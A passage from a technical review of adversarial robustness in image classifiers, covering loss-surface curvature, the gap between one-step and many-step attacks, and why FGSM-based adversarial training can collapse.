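Another reason to use a finite h, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note, is that the logits of a ReLU network have zero curvature everywhere except at the creases. The cross-entropy loss still has some curvature, which comes from turning logits into probabilities. Qin and colleagues write this part of the curvature as

$$J^{\top}\big(\operatorname{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}\big)J$$

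Here p is the vector of class probabilities and J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the pixels. Between creases, this expression is the entire Hessian of a ReLU network's loss. It has no negative eigenvalues, so it cannot be used to detect a crease where the loss bends downwards.

With two classes, the middle factor reduces to p(1 − p), where p is now the probability of the true class. This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.0001 when p is 0.9999. If J stays the same, greater confidence alone can therefore cut a network's measured curvature by a factor of about 2,500.

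The simplest way to make a network more confident is to multiply all its logits by a constant c above 1. This changes no predicted label, so it neither creates nor removes adversarial examples, but it changes the smoothness measures. For example, a two-class linear classifier might give the true class a logit 2 higher than the wrong class, with an attacker who can shift this margin by up to 3 in either direction, which is enough to change the predicted label. If the attacker lowers the original margin by s, the loss after scaling is log(1 + e^{c(s−2)}).

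| Logit scale c | Slope at the input | Second derivative at the input | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.0025 | 0.011 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.00000002 | 0.0000002 | 10.0 |

The classifiers in all three rows assign the same labels. The version with c = 10 is by far the roughest when measured by γ, but the smoothest when measured by the second derivative. Gradient alignment is 1 in every row because the gradient always points the same way. With more than two classes, alignment can also change with scale, since rescaling changes how much each wrong class contributes to the gradient.

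The curvature measure of Srinivas and colleagues divides the size of the Hessian by the size of the gradient, and gives 0.055, 0.88 and 10 for the three rows. It still depends on the scale, but the tiny gradient in the last row does not distort it. Comparing γ or curvature between two networks means little unless their logits have similar scales.

The last row also shows how vanishing gradients make a surface look linear. At s = 1, halfway to the change of label, the loss is still below 0.00005, so anyone who measured only that far would see a flat plane. At c = 100 the slope at the input is around 10⁻⁸⁵, which is too small for the single-precision numbers that networks normally use, so a computer rounds it to zero. FGSM then leaves the image unchanged, the Hessian is zero, and alignment is undefined because a zero vector has no direction. A search for γ that starts at any s below about 1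 also does not move and returns zero. The attacker can still change the label by choosing an s above 2.

### The gap between one step and many

A more direct approach is to run both attacks and compare the results. The gap in robust accuracy is

$$\text{gap} = A_{\text{FGSM}} - A_{\text{PGD}}$$

where A is the robust accuracy under each attack. A similar comparison uses the average losses that the two attacks reach. Both versions measure what an attacker gains from extra steps, and need no assumptions about how the surface bends. Most of the cost comes from the stronger attack. Andriushchenko and Flammarion use 50 steps and ten restarts, or up to 500 gradients per image, and run this attack on 1,000 test images.

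In the one-variable example, FGSM and PGD both go from 0 to −1 and stop at a loss of 0.2. The gap between their losses is zero, although the maximum loss is 1.9. A random start gives PGD a 35% chance of finding that maximum. A zero gap therefore shows that extra steps from the same starting point do not increase the loss, which is also true when every step moves away from the maximum.

The accuracy gap between FGSM and PGD also disappears when both attacks always succeed. If a network's accuracy is zero under FGSM, it is also zero under PGD (provided PGD is at least as strong), even if PGD reaches a much higher loss. A radius that is too large for a network can therefore make its loss surface look smooth. The average loss is more informative in such cases, but it depends on the scale of the logits.

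Published gaps also do not always compare a one-step attack with a many-step attack. In the CIFAR-10 results of Qin and colleagues, the attack labelled "weak" is a 20-step version of FGSM, so a small gap between it and their strongest attack does not show how well a one-step attack would do.

### The same function in 3,072 dimensions

The one-variable example makes random points look more useful than they are. On a line, a random point often lands far from the input in the direction that matters. In an image, it almost never does. To see this, choose a pattern of signs sᵢ, one for each of the 3,072 entries of a CIFAR-10 image, and let t be the average movement along that pattern:

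$$t = \frac{1}{3072}\sum_{i=1}^{3072} \frac{s_i\,\delta_i}{\varepsilon}$$

Then t again runs from −1 to 1, and the loss can be the same L(t) as before. For a random point in the box, the terms mostly cancel, so t has a standard deviation of 1/96, or about 0.01. The crease at t = 0.3 is about 29 standard deviations from the mean.

| Quantity | One variable | 3,072 pixel values |
|---|---|---|
| Highest loss in the box | 1.9 | 1.9 |
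| True γ | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| γ from one search with a random start | 2.1 in 35% of searches, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Mean gradient alignment | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Second derivative at the input | 0 | 0 |
| Gap between FGSM and PGD from the input | 0 | 0 |
| Chance that a random start leads PGD to the maximum | 35% | practically none |

Every estimate in the right-hand column matches what a perfectly linear surface would give, and restarts no longer help. Stepping against the gradient would find the maximum immediately, but only because the example has one relevant direction.

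The example function was built so that its worst point is hard to find, so it gives little evidence about how often this happens in trained networks. On 512 CIFAR-10 test images, Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared the linearisation error of FGSM perturbations with that of random perturbations that also moved every pixel by 8/255. The error was much larger along the FGSM direction, both in an ordinary network and in one trained with PGD. Random sampling therefore understates how much the surface bends in the direction of the attack. But much of the bending seems to lie where a comparison of attacks can detect it, unlike in the example.

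### What a two-dimensional plot can show

Many papers also include a picture of the loss surface. They choose two directions u and v and plot

$$P(a,b) = \ell(x + a\,u + b\,v)$$

over a grid of values for a and b. This needs only forward passes, one per grid point, but it shows two directions out of thousands, usually for one image. The choice of directions matters most. Qin and colleagues use an adversarial perturbation for one direction and a random vector for the other. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues pair a random vector with the direction perpendicular to the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted label changes. Either way, the plot includes a direction in which the loss ought to rise.

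*DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) instead plots the loss along two random directions. Its defence passes each ImageNet photograph through one of four small trained filters, chosen at random, before a fixed classifier labels it. The plot has 41 by 41 points and extends 3/255 from the image along each direction. Each point is an average over 128 random draws, so the whole plot takes about 215,000 forward passes. The surface is smooth and nearly flat, with the loss varying by only about 0.00004 to 0.00005. Guesmi and Shafique take this as a sign that the defence does not rely on gradient obfuscation.

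Their own measurements suggest that the plot would look nearly flat even without any special smoothness. They report a median gradient length of 1.67 for a network called ViT-B/16, whose input of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 entries. The slope along a random direction of length 1 is therefore typically 1.67 divided by the square root of 150,528, or about 0.004. Across the plot's full width of 6/255, that slope changes the loss by about 0.0001, which is in the range of what the plot shows. Moving the same distance along the gradient would change the loss by about 0.04, some 800 to 1,000 times as much as the plot shows.

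The plot also covers only a small region around the image. If the two directions have length 1, as the word "orthonormal" in the paper implies, the edge of the plot is about 0.012 from the image. A perturbation that changes every pixel by 4/255 has a length of about 6, roughly 500 times that distance.

The loss does have steep directions outside the plot. With 20 random draws per step, PGD at 4/255 cut the accuracy of the defended ViT-B/16 from 80.48% to 38.57%. Guesmi and Shafique also trained the filters so that their gradients would disagree, but the plot cannot show how much they disagree because it averages the loss over the draws.

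A second check in the same paper has a similar weakness. For ten random directions per image, Guesmi and Shafique compared the slope predicted by the gradient with the slope they measured from nearby loss values. The median difference was between 0.005 and 0.008, depending on the distance between the points. They treat this difference as small, but a typical slope along a random direction is only about 0.004, so the difference is at least as large as the slope itself.

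## Does adversarial training by itself make the surface smoother?

Adversarial training makes the loss surface much smoother than ordinary training does, provided that the training attack takes enough steps. The original evidence for this was a measurement of curvature in 2018 and one of linearisation error in 2019. But the surface is still not smooth enough for one-step attacks to be as strong as many-step attacks. On standard networks published in 2026, robust accuracy is around ten percentage points higher under FGSM than under long PGD attacks, and one study found that a gap of this kind widens during training.

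### Curvature before and after

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues first trained ResNet-18 networks in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, then fine-tuned them on adversarial examples for 20 and 10 epochs respectively. Starting from trained networks helped them separate the effect of the adversarial examples from the other effects of training from scratch. They generated the examples with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly treats the classifier as linear and moves the image towards the nearest change of label.

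They then compared the eigenvalues of the input Hessian, sorted and averaged over 100 test images. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network had only a few large eigenvalues, at the two ends of this profile, which is plotted on an axis from about −2 to 4. The fine-tuned network's profile fits between −0.04 and 0.06, so the largest eigenvalues fell by well over a factor of ten. The negative eigenvalues, which make FGSM overshoot, also shrank in magnitude. The SVHN networks changed in the same way.

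The cosine between the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature rises from 0.43 to 0.90, which is consistent with the network's logits having become nearly linear. If a two-class network has exactly linear logits, all the curvature of its loss lies along the gradient, so the cosine is 1. The curvature that remains after fine-tuning may therefore come largely from converting logits into probabilities.

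Attacks on the CIFAR-10 networks at a radius of 4/255 agree with the curvature measurements:

| Attack | Robust accuracy, ordinary network | Robust accuracy, fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

Fine-tuning cut the difference between FGSM and 20-step PGD from 37.8 points on the ordinary network to 4.1. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call this somewhat paradoxical because the fine-tuned network is harder to fool, but a simple attack fools it almost as often as a complex one.

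The eigenvalues alone would be weaker evidence because they also depend on the scale of the logits. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) finds that normalised curvature, which adjusts for the size of the gradient, is more than a thousand times lower after adversarial training than after ordinary training. Smaller logits are unlikely to explain such a large drop. For a two-class linear classifier, the Hessian divided by the gradient is proportional to the logit scale times the probability of the true class. If the classifier is correct both before and after adversarial training, that probability can at most halve, so the logits would have to shrink at least 500-fold.

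### How many training steps it takes

DeepFool takes several steps, so the fine-tuning experiment could not show whether a weaker training attack would smooth the surface as well. Qin and colleagues tested this by training Wide-ResNet-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10 with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps of PGD at 8/255. They tracked the linearisation error γ throughout training, then attacked each trained network towards every wrong class in turn, with 200 steps and 20 restarts.

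| Training steps | Order of magnitude of γ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 84.42% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 10 | 83.67% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 87.70% | 45.91% |
| 8 | 0.1 | 87.20% | 46.03% |
| 16 | 0.1 | 86.78% | 46.14% |

FGSM's loss can fall short of the true maximum by at most 2γ. With γ around 10, this limit is about 20, which is too loose to be useful because a network that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of only 2.3. With γ around 0.1, the limit is about 0.2, so FGSM comes close to the true maximum. A search for γ can only underestimate it, so the high values are reliable evidence that γ is large, but gradient masking could have made the low values too low.

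Nearly all the improvement came between two and four steps. Going from four to sixteen quadrupled the attack's computation but raised robust accuracy by only 0.23 points. Qin and colleagues attribute the failures at one and two steps to a jagged loss surface on which the short training attack no longer found the adversarial examples. These failures were hard to detect from clean accuracy, which was only about three points lower with one step than with four.

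These measurements of γ used training images, on which an adversarially trained network is most robust. Two-step training also gave much higher values of γ than 20-step training when measured on the CIFAR-10 test set, so the difference carries over to new images. This second comparison does not show where between two and 20 steps the change occurs.

### A gap that widens during training

Neither experiment shows that the surface keeps getting smoother as adversarial training goes on. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Batch-in-Batch*, observed something closer to the opposite when they tracked the success rates of a one-step attack and PGD-10 on several networks during training on CIFAR-10. As training progressed, PGD-10 became much more successful than the one-step attack. This happened both in a network trained with one-step attacks and in one trained with PGD-10, which should have had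 a fairly smooth surface, judging by the γ experiment.

The one-step attack was N-FGSM, a variant of FGSM that adds random noise of up to 2ε to each pixel, computes the gradient at the noisy point, and takes a signed step of ε without clipping the total change to the usual limit of ε. A pixel can therefore move by up to 3ε. On a linear surface, the effects of the noise would mostly cancel and N-FGSM would raise the loss about as much as PGD-10, so a growing gap between the two attacks does indicate growing non-linearity. But N-FGSM usually computes the gradient at a point outside the ε limit, and some of the non-linearity may also lie outside it, where it would not affect an attacker who stays within the limit.

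Part of the widening is also unavoidable. Early in training the network gets most images wrong even without an attack, so the results of two attacks can't differ much until the network resists some attacks.

Learning may add curvature as well. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) tracked curvature on versions of CIFAR-10 with artificial class-related patterns added to the images. Curvature rose quickly in the first epochs under both FGSM and PGD training, then exploded around the eighth epoch only in the runs that collapsed. It did not rise on a version whose added patterns were already robust. The paper's explanation is that the loss surface becomes more curved when a network learns to combine several features of an image, which is unnecessary when one robust feature is enough.

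So adversarial training can leave a network far smoother than ordinary training does, even though the network becomes less smooth than it was in its early epochs. The small values of γ can also occur alongside a visible gap in accuracy, because a small difference in loss is enough to change the predicted label of an image near a decision boundary.

### Does overfitting explain the widening?

Networks tend to overfit during long adversarial training. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that robust error on CIFAR-10 test images was 8.2 points higher at the end of training than at its lowest. They called this effect robust overfitting and also saw it with one-step training and other variants. It is gradual, unlike catastrophic overfitting, in which robustness collapses suddenly.

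Wu and colleagues did not test whether overfitting caused their widening gap, but they trained long enough for it to occur. They trained for 75 epochs and cut the learning rate tenfold after epochs 28 and 56, and low learning rates let a network fit its training images more closely. However, robust overfitting is a loss of robustness on new images, and they measured both success rates on the training images. Overfitting could therefore widen their gap only indirectly, for instance if memorising the training images makes the loss surface around them more curved.

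*Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports each network's accuracy on test images at its best epoch and at its last. One network was trained with MART, a variant of many-step adversarial training that uses clean images alongside the attacked ones. Between the two epochs, its accuracy under FGSM rose from 64.94% to 65.12%, while its accuracy under 50-step PGD fell from 53.53% to 52.60%. The gap between the two accuracies grew from 11.4 points to 12.5, as one would expect if the surface had become slightly more curved.

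On this evidence, overfitting adds about one point to a gap that already exceeds eleven points when the network is at its best. It might add more elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues cut the learning rate only for the last ten of 110 epochs, and the MART network lost less than one point of accuracy under PGD over those ten epochs, compared with the 8.2 points that Rice, Wong and Kolter saw.

Two other findings connect overfitting with curvature. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) shows that networks overfit less when their activation functions bend less. An activation function is the non-linear operation, such as ReLU, that each unit applies to its input. The gap also did not widen in the same way when Wu and colleagues trained only on attacked images that the network still got wrong, which they compare to stopping training early for each image separately.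 That method also changed how the attack chose its starting points and made the networks less confident, so the result does not isolate overfitting as the cause.

The most plausible explanation is that ordinary learning creates the gap and overfitting then widens it. Testing this properly would require running FGSM and PGD at the same radius on both training and test images after every epoch.

### The gap in 2026

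Both papers in the table below tested ResNet-18 networks at a radius of 8/255. The PGD column gives results for the longest PGD attack each paper ran, which was 100 steps in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) and 50 steps in Zhao and colleagues' paper. Where a paper reports the best epoch separately, the table uses the network from that epoch.

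| Training method | Data | Source | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack | FGSM minus PGD | FGSM minus AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 10-step | CIFAR-10 | Gonçalves and colleagues | 56.96% | 47.51% | 44.28% | 9.5 | 12.7 |
| Standard, 10-step | CIFAR-100 | Gonçalves and colleagues | 29.83% | 24.16% | 21.26% | 5.7 | 8.6 |
| Standard, 10-step, with A3 | CIFAR-10 | Gonçalves and colleagues | 62.43% | 57.01% | 47.28% | 5.4 | 15.2 |
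| MART, 10-step | CIFAR-10 | Zhao and colleagues | 64.94% | 53.53% | 47.74% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| FGSM with a random start | CIFAR-10 | Zhao and colleagues | 62.00% | 45.96% | 42.80% | 16.0 | 19.2 |

With standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, accuracy is 9.5 points higher under FGSM than under PGD. For the network that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017, the gap was 10.3 points, measured with 20-step PGD. Architectures and attack settings differ, but there is no sign that the gap has closed. AutoAttack accuracy for this kind of training has changed little too. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports 46.95% for a similar network trained with PGD-10, at the smallest of four radii.

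A small difference in accuracy between FGSM and PGD can still mean that FGSM misses many of the adversarial examples PGD finds. The standard CIFAR-10 network classified 85.04% of clean images correctly. FGSM reduced this by 28.1 percentage points and 100-step PGD by 37.5, so FGSM's reduction was about three quarters of PGD's. On CIFAR-100, where clean accuracy was 59.26%, it was 84% of PGD's. The gap between the attacks is smaller on CIFAR-100, both in points and as a share of PGD's reduction.

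The network in the last row of the table trained on one-step attacks and did not collapse. Its 42.80% accuracy under AutoAttack shows that one-step training can produce real robustness. But the network's gap between FGSM and PGD is the largest in the table, and a one-step attack did only 57% as much damage as a 50-step attack. Much of the work on fast training, including *FastAT Benchmark*, studies penalties meant to improve on this.

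A3, proposed by Gonçalves and colleagues, is a small module that rescales signals inside the network. It cuts the gap between FGSM and PGD from 9.5 points to 5.4, so by that measure the surface looks smoother. But AutoAttack lowers accuracy a further 9.7 points below PGD, compared with 3.2 for the standard network. An attack labelled C&W, after a method that uses the margin between logits instead of cross-entropy, already lowers accuracy to 52.33%. So following the cross-entropy gradient misses many adversarial examples around the A3 network, however many steps an attacker takes. The module still improves accuracy under AutoAttack by three points, much less than the 9.5-point gain under PGD.

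The figures are hard to compare across papers. The MART network is eight points more accurate than the standard one under FGSM but only 3.5 points more accurate under AutoAttack, and the methods and possibly the details of the FGSM test differ. Within each paper, accuracy under FGSM is always well above accuracy under PGD, which is always above accuracy under AutoAttack. The drop from FGSM to PGD measures the effect of extra steps, while the further drop to AutoAttack also reflects the other kinds of attack it includes.

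### Why sharper weights are a separate matter

In *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at radii of 0, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 and estimated the 20 largest eigenvalues of the Hessian of the loss with respect to the weights. They took the loss at the worst perturbation PGD could find for each setting of the weights. The eigenvalues grew with the radius, even after an adjustment for the overall size of the loss. Because these eigenvalues measure curvature in the weights, their growth need not contradict the finding that adversarial training smooths the loss as a function of the input.

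Their one-weight example shows how far the two surfaces can differ. The input is x = 1, the weight is θ, and the loss is log(1 + e^{θx}). An attacker may change x by up to ε, so the worst input is 1 + ε when θ is positive and 1 − ε when θ is negative. The worst input switches as θ passes through zero, so the slope of the worst-case loss with respect to θ jumps there, leaving a kink in the surface. The kink is sharper when ε is larger. The slope jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 with ε = 0.6, and from −0.1 to 1.1 with ε = 1.2.

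At θ = 0, where the weight surface has its kink, the loss is log 2 for every x, so the input surface is flat and no attack can raise the loss. Liu and colleagues found similar switching in real networks. When they moved the weights in opposite directions along the sharpest direction of the weight surface, the perturbations PGD found for the two resulting networks were much less similar than when they moved the weights along a random direction. Such switching makes training harder because a small update to the weights can change which perturbation is worst. But an attacker faces fixed weights, so how well a single step works depends only on how the loss bends between the image and the edge of the box.

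## Why can training against one-step attacks collapse?

In FGSM training, the weights determine both the loss and the attack. Training can therefore lower the loss either by making perturbations less harmful or by bending the loss surface so that FGSM produces a perturbation that happens to be harmless. Researchers largely agree that a collapsed network's loss surface is bent in this way, but they disagree about what causes it.

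### Two ways to lower the training loss

Let t measure progress along the FGSM direction, from 0 at the image to 1 at the full step, and suppose the loss is 0.3 + 1.5t. With two classes, any loss above 0.693 is an error, so the network misclassifies the image after the full step, where the loss is 1.8. Training could flatten the slope to 0.2. It could also leave the first half of the path as it is and make the loss fall back to 0.3 over the second half.

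| Surface | Loss at the image | Loss at the full step | Highest loss along the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Flattened | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bent | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.05 |

FGSM training minimizes only the loss at the full step, and the bent surface has the lowest such loss of the three. A step half that size still fools the network, but the gradient at the image is the same as before, so FGSM keeps taking the full, harmless step. PGD would stop near the peak because it recomputes the gradient along the way.

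Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, put this argument in general form. One-step training replaces the worst perturbation with the attack's output, so a sufficiently flexible network can reach a near-zero training loss at two very different kinds of minimum:

$$L(x_{\text{FGSM}}) \approx \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta) \approx 0 \qquad\text{or}\qquad L(x_{\text{FGSM}}) \ll \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta)$$

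They call the second kind degenerate and compare it to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective without doing what its designer wanted.

The argument proves that a bad solution exists, but not that training will find it. Each weight update holds the perturbation fixed. Differentiating through the attack would change little, because the derivative of the sign function is zero almost everywhere. So no part of the update directly favors weights that make FGSM perturb the image in a less harmful direction. The bend in the loss surface must arise as a side effect of lowering the loss at the attacked point without constraining it between that point and the image.

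Training against a one-step attack starts out well and fails later. Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, trained a Wide-ResNet-28-10 network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM. After 4,000 updates, FGSM and PGD at 8/255 reached similar average losses. After 60,000, PGD reached a much higher loss than FGSM, and plots of the loss surface showed sharp curvature near the images. With PGD training, the two attacks' losses stayed close throughout.

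### Evidence from transferred attacks

An attacker can avoid misleading gradients by computing a perturbation on one network and using it against another. Tramèr and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with two versions of the Inception v3 network, one trained in the ordinary way and one trained on one-step attacks. Their one-step attack, Step-LL, is a variant of FGSM that moves the image towards the class the network considers least likely. Both networks misclassified 22.0% of clean images. Under attacks at a radius of 16/256, their error rates were:

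| Attack | Ordinary network | Network trained on one-step attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Step-LL | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Step-LL transferred from Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Random step, then Step-LL | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two-step version | 86.3% | 58.3% |

An attacker with full access to the adversarially trained network did less damage with Step-LL than one who had never used its gradients. Training reduced the error under transferred attacks from 43.8% to 36.3%, a much smaller benefit than the improvement under Step-LL suggests. The random step moves half the radius in a random direction before computing the gradient. On the adversarially trained network, it worked better than computing an extra gradient at the image, so the gradient there was less useful than a random direction. The same comparison had the opposite result on a second network, Inception ResNet v2.

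The average gradient was longer in the adversarially trained network than in the ordinary one (0.17 versus 0.10), so the gradients had not simply vanished. But the cosine between one-step and many-step perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02, and the one-step attack reached 7% of the highest loss that an iterative attack could find, down from 19%. The one-step attack approximated the iterative attack poorly even on the ordinary network, and adversarial training made the approximation worse.

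The perturbations had also become weaker. Those computed on the adversarially trained network produced an error rate of 31.1% on an undefended Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for those computed on the ordinary Inception v3. If training had only taught the network to withstand strong perturbations, the perturbations computed on it should have remained strong against other networks.

Tramèr and colleagues then weakened the link between the weights and the attack by taking some of the training perturbations from other, fixed networks. Training cannot make those perturbations less harmful by bending the network's own loss surface. The one-step attack's share of the highest loss rose from 7% to 13% or 18%, depending on the set of networks. This increase fits their account, but the resulting networks remained vulnerable to white-box attacks with several steps.

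### What random starts do

Tramèr and colleagues also trained with their random step on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The network classified more than 90% of images correctly under the training attack but 18.0% under 20-step PGD. Wong and colleagues got much better results by drawing the starting point uniformly from the whole box and then taking a step of the full radius instead of half of it. In ten MNIST runs at a radius of 0.3, the original method gave a robust accuracy of 34.58%, with a standard deviation of 36 points, while the new one gave 86.21%, with a standard deviation of less than one point.

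Wong and colleagues also used integer programming, rather than an attack, to calculate the exact robustness of two small MNIST networks at a radius of 0.1. The verified accuracy was 96.8% after one-step training and 96.7% after PGD training. One-step training can therefore reach a minimum where the network is robust, at least on an easy task.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the result depended on both the starting point and the step size:

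| Starting point | Step size | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| The image itself | 8/255 | 0.00% |
| The previous batch's perturbation | 8/255 | 42.37% |
| A random point | 8/255 | 44.01% |
| A random point | 10/255 | 46.06% |
| A random point | 16/255 | 0.00% |

Wong and colleagues suggested that training fails because the perturbations lack variety. FGSM started from the original image moves pixels to the edge of the allowed range, and so does a step of 16/255 from any point in that range. They argued that a network trained only on such perturbations becomes robust only to them.

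Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested whether variety is essential by running PGD training with every perturbation pushed out to a corner of the box. This gave a robust accuracy of 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, whereas it should have failed like FGSM if variety were essential. Success depends on whether the corner is a harmful one. They explain that a random start shortens the average perturbation and so keeps it where the linear approximation is more accurate, which also accounts for the failure at large step sizes.

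Wong and colleagues' broader claim that random-start FGSM is as effective as PGD training has not held up well either. In their own experiments, seven-step PGD training with the same speed-ups reached 50.69% robust accuracy, over four points more than the best one-step run. At 16/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured 22.24% for random-start FGSM and 30.65% for ten-step PGD training. Random starts also seem to delay collapse more than prevent it. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), using them delayed collapse from about the 20th epoch to the 70th.

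*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) offers a different explanation, that random starts help a network recover from collapse. Its experiment used FGSM without random starts but switched to PGD for a few batches whenever collapse began. The network collapsed and recovered several times and still ended up robust, while ordinary random-start training collapsed permanently after about 15,000 batches. The two explanations are compatible because shorter perturbations could make collapse less likely, and once collapse begins, a random start could sometimes land where the gradient is still useful.

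### Distorted decision boundaries

Kim, Lee and Lee proposed in 2021 that a distorted decision boundary causes the collapse. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) describes the distortion: the network withstands the largest allowed perturbation but not some smaller ones in the same direction. This happens on the bent surface in the example above, where the full step is harmless but the half step is not. According to *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), Kim, Lee and Lee's remedy is to search for a suitable step size for each image.

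Other measurements place the harmful perturbations inside the box. When Wong and colleagues ran PGD on a collapsed network, it changed many pixels by less than the full radius, whereas on a robust network most changes were close to the limit. *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2020) tracked this effect during training with an attack that produces a weighted average of corners. The result is a corner if the gradient's signs stay the same at every step, but if they change, the corners partly cancel and the perturbation gets shorter. In a network trained with FGSM at 8/255, robustness peaked around epoch 15, and the perturbations shortened as robustness collapsed around epoch 23. The change also showed up with a two-step version of the attack, even though that version fooled the network on only 16% of images.

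Distortion describes a collapsed network well but only partly explains the collapse. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) comes closer to a mechanism, arguing that training with large steps may reduce the loss only near the edge of the box while the loss inside rises. In its experiments on different subsets of CIFAR-10, images with large gradients led to collapse at smaller step sizes. That result makes sense if a steep surface gives training more loss to remove at the edge, but it doesn't explain why a run that has been stable for many epochs suddenly fails.

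### Collapse as weight drift

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, looked for the cause of the collapse in the network's weights. Pan trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255, following the FastAT Benchmark's procedure. In one epoch, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45% to 0.5%. To see what happened within that epoch, Pan repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches, along with their exponential moving average, a running average in which older weights count for less and less.

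| Measurement | Before the 100 batches | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD-10 | 44% | 11% |
| Accuracy on clean images | 73% | 80% |
| Cosine between the training attack and a PGD direction | 0.82 | 0.00 |

The network's accuracy on clean images rose as it lost its robustness, so tracking that accuracy would not have revealed the collapse. Checkpoints at shorter intervals showed that robustness fell over about 75 batches. The cosine began to decline 200 to 300 batches earlier and dropped from 0.79 to 0.32 before robustness fell. About 16% of the images the network had classified robustly failed at least 100 batches before the median, and these tended to be images where the correct class had led by a small margin. A second, independently trained network lost robustness on the images in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

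The averaged weights kept an accuracy of 44–46% under PGD-10 throughout. The short window partly explains this, because with Pan's decay rate of 0.9995 per batch, weights from before the 100 batches still make up 95% of the average at the end. Longer records from the benchmark give better evidence. In 11 CIFAR-10 runs where the weights collapsed, the averaged weights collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in four runs and had not collapsed by the end of training in the other seven.

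Pan's central test moves in a straight line from the averaged weights w̄ to the current weights w:

$$w(\alpha) = \bar{w} + \alpha\,(w - \bar{w}), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

Pan tested 12 pairs of checkpoints, six from before the collapse and six from after it, and recomputed the training attack, the training loss and the accuracy under PGD-10 at each α. The training loss changed by no more than 7.5% on any path. On the six later paths, accuracy under PGD-10 fell by 69–77% of its starting value, mostly beyond α = 0.6. No barrier of high training loss separated the robust weights from the collapsed ones, and the collapsed weights did not have a lower loss.

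Pan concludes that training drifts away from a good solution in directions where the loss barely changes, rather than finding a better one. The gradient along these directions is almost zero, so little pushes the weights back. This is consistent with the two minima that Tramèr and colleagues describe, which also have similar training losses. Pan adds that a short, nearly flat path can connect them.

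How level the path is depends on the scale. The procedure smooths the labels by 0.4, giving part of the target probability to the wrong classes. Even a perfect network then has a loss of about 1.5, while one that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of 2.3. If Pan measured this smoothed loss, a 7.5% change from, say, 1.8 would be about a sixth of the range from 1.5 to 2.3. That is small next to the drop in robustness, but too large to rule out some pressure from the training objective.

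Pan states the theory as three informal propositions: almost no force acts on the weights along these flat directions, averaging removes unbiased drift, and resetting the weights to their average is safe. The second has a gap, because a weight average is an average of positions rather than steps. The average of many unbiased random steps shrinks towards zero, but the running average of an unbiased random walk's positions moves away from the start, with a mean squared distance that grows about a third as fast as the walk's.

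More seriously, the assumption of unbiased drift fails for plain FGSM training, the method whose collapse Pan recorded, as Pan acknowledges. The drift there has a persistent bias that moves the average too, and resetting to the average does not rescue the training. If the weights move consistently in one direction, something is pushing them, which is better explained by an incentive to bend the surface than by random drift.

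Resets did work with a different one-step method, which Pan designed to keep the averaged weights robust by penalising differences between clean and attacked outputs. Without resets, two of its four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed. Four other runs used a rule that reset the weights whenever validation accuracy under PGD-10 fell more than eight points below its best. None had a lasting collapse, and their mean AutoAttack accuracy was 50.45%, though the rule intervened in only one of them. Resetting a run at a fixed epoch also rescued it, so returning to the averaged weights was enough. Pan notes that four successes are still consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. In another run without resets, accuracy stayed high on the validation images but not on the test images, a failure the rule cannot detect.

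### Learned triggers and abnormal examples

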